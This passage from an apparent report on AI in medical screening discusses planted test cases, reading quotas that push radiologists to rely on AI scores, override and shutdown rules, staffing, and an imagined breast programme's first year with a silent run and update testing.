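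Planting cases makes a rare event common enough to measure. At the German rate of about one cancer per 7,700 examinations tagged as normal, a radiologist who reads 3,000 of them a year would encounter one about every two and a half years. If she read 5,000 examinations a year in total and the programme planted one case in every 500, she would be tested ten times a year.

Ten extra readings take only a few minutes, but planted cases may raise the recall rate, because readers who expect more cancers tend to recall more women. For every 5,000 women screened, each rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean recalling 5 more, most of them healthy. The system must also remove every planted case before anyone books an appointment or counts the results. If managers use the scores to punish individuals, radiologists will protect themselves by recalling too many women. It would be safer to tell each reader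 her own results privately and give managers only the total.

Official advice so far leans towards practice rather than planted cases. The Royal College recommends practising overrides away from patients, while the European endoscopy society's six statements mention neither unaided sessions nor planted cases. The society does ask clinics to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after the introduction of AI. The measurements taken beforehand matter most, because a clinic that starts measuring after the tool arrives can never recover its baseline.

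### How a reading quota lets the tool decide

AHRQ notes that people are especially likely to over-rely on automation under time pressure or a heavy workload. Hospitals often buy AI because staff are short of time, so the people using it may be those least able to check it.

A quota for the number of images read per session can displace a radiologist's judgement even if nobody tells her to skip an image. Suppose a session lasts 150 minutes and the tool gives 60% of images a low score. If the radiologist spends a minute on each of the other images and divides the remaining time among the low-scoring ones, a higher quota leaves her less time for each low-scoring image.

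| Images per session | Low-scoring images | Other images | Time left per low-scoring image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | 60 | 60 seconds |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 35 seconds |
| 250 | 150 | 100 | 20 seconds |
| 300 | 180 | 120 | 10 seconds |

If the higher-scoring images are harder and take 75 seconds each, a radiologist with a quota of 300 has no time left for the low-scoring ones. The radiologist would still open and sign them, but the tool's score would determine the result.

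A programme can prevent this by setting a minimum reading time first and calculating the quota from it. With at least 30 seconds for each low-scoring image and a minute for each of the others, the session in the table can contain no more than 214 images. The software can record how long each image stays open, but not whether anyone searched it. Thirty seconds is not a proven threshold, but the rule stops managers from setting quotas that allow less time.

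Rules for overriding the tool should also be in place before the first disagreement. Any reader should be able to recall a woman the tool has cleared, without asking permission or doing more paperwork than agreeing would require. Readers should also be able to move an image they think is in the wrong place in the queue. Managers should not judge readers' performance by how many overrides they make, since both a high and a low number can be appropriate.

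The programme should write down in advance what would make it switch the tool off, such as a sudden change in the share of images flagged or an update that nobody has tested locally. The Royal College recommends making one person responsible for monitoring. That person also needs the authority to stop the tool, because a committee that meets every three months would respond too slowly.

An AI tool may have problems that justify withdrawing it but do not appear in its accuracy figures. European Medical Journal's *Ethical AI in Radiology* (2026) reports a talk by the radiologist Susan Cheng Shelmerdine about an AI pathway that a hospital service withdrew in 2025 despite its apparent success. Staff were cautiously optimistic before the launch, but a month later their feedback was largely negative, mainly because of disrupted work and delays. Another speaker at the same congress argued that surveys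 cannot replace structured monitoring, which should cover technical reliability, diagnostic performance and the effect on users (European Medical Journal). The withdrawn pathway suggests that a programme needs both surveys and structured monitoring.

A programme can stop using an AI tool only if it has enough staff to do the work without it. If it had cut its reading staff by 44%, to match the saving in the Swedish trial, the remaining staff would have 79% more readings to do once the tool was switched off. The programme would have to delay screening, pay for outside readers or keep using a tool it no longer trusted. In February 2026 three British professional bodies called for "a properly trained and funded workforce" to accompany AI (Society of Radiographers, *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians*, 2026). They have an interest in asking for this, but the staffing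 figures above support their request.

### An imagined programme's first year

Suppose a regional breast programme screens 50,000 women a year, invites each woman every two years and uses double reading. It buys an AI tool and takes the following steps.

| Stage | What the programme does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Asks the supplier which patients the tool suits and which cancers it tends to miss | Judgement, following official guidance |
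| First three months | Runs the tool without showing readers the results | Evidence: silent running in England revealed a cut-off that needed changing |
| Choice of role | Has one radiologist read most images and two read the highest-scoring ones | Evidence: the Swedish randomised trial |
| Training | Has readers practise on local images, some with wrong outputs | Judgement: the trials do not show how much training helps |
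| Workload | Sets a minimum reading time and keeps all reading posts for three years | Mostly judgement, with some evidence about time pressure |
| Launch | Records first judgements in one session out of ten | Judgement |
| One month later | Asks staff about delays and false alarms, and can pause the tool | Judgement, prompted by one withdrawn pathway |
| Eighth month | Tests a software update before using it | Evidence that performance can shift, plus official guidance |

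The silent run covers 12,500 women, in whom radiologists find 75 cancers. The tool flags 66 of them, a sensitivity of 88%. With so few cancers, the true sensitivity could be from about 79% to 94%, and the 88% figure leaves out the cancers that the radiologists missed. Li and Wang recommend comparing the existing pathway with that pathway plus AI, including what clinicians do with the output. The silent run cannot make this comparison because nobody has acted on the tool's output yet, so the programme relies on the Swedish trial for it.

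The programme keeps the images from the silent run. When the supplier sends an update, the programme tests the new version on the same 75 cancers. The new version misses five that the old one found and finds no additional ones. In ordinary work, nobody would have noticed this change for months. The person responsible keeps the old version running and sends the five images to the supplier. She also checks that the department's software inventory states the version in use. British rules have required this inventory since October 2024 for programs that help to interpret X-rays and similar images.

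At the first yearly review, the programme has found 320 cancers, up from 300 in the year before the tool was introduced. The increase is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. Recalls are more informative because they are more common. They have risen from 1,000 to 1,100, more than chance would usually produce, so the reviewers check which flags caused the extra recalls and whether the cut-off is too low.

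The review is too early to show whether readers are missing cancers that the tool did not mark. At the rate in the Swedish trial's AI group, about 78 of the 50,000 women would have an interval cancer, but the women have been followed for only six months on average. The last of them will not be due for their next screening until the end of the third year. The managers want to cut two reading posts now because the workload has fallen by over 40%. The programme refuses because it could not quickly rehire those readers if there turned out to be too many interval cancers. It gives the spare hours to women waiting for further tests.
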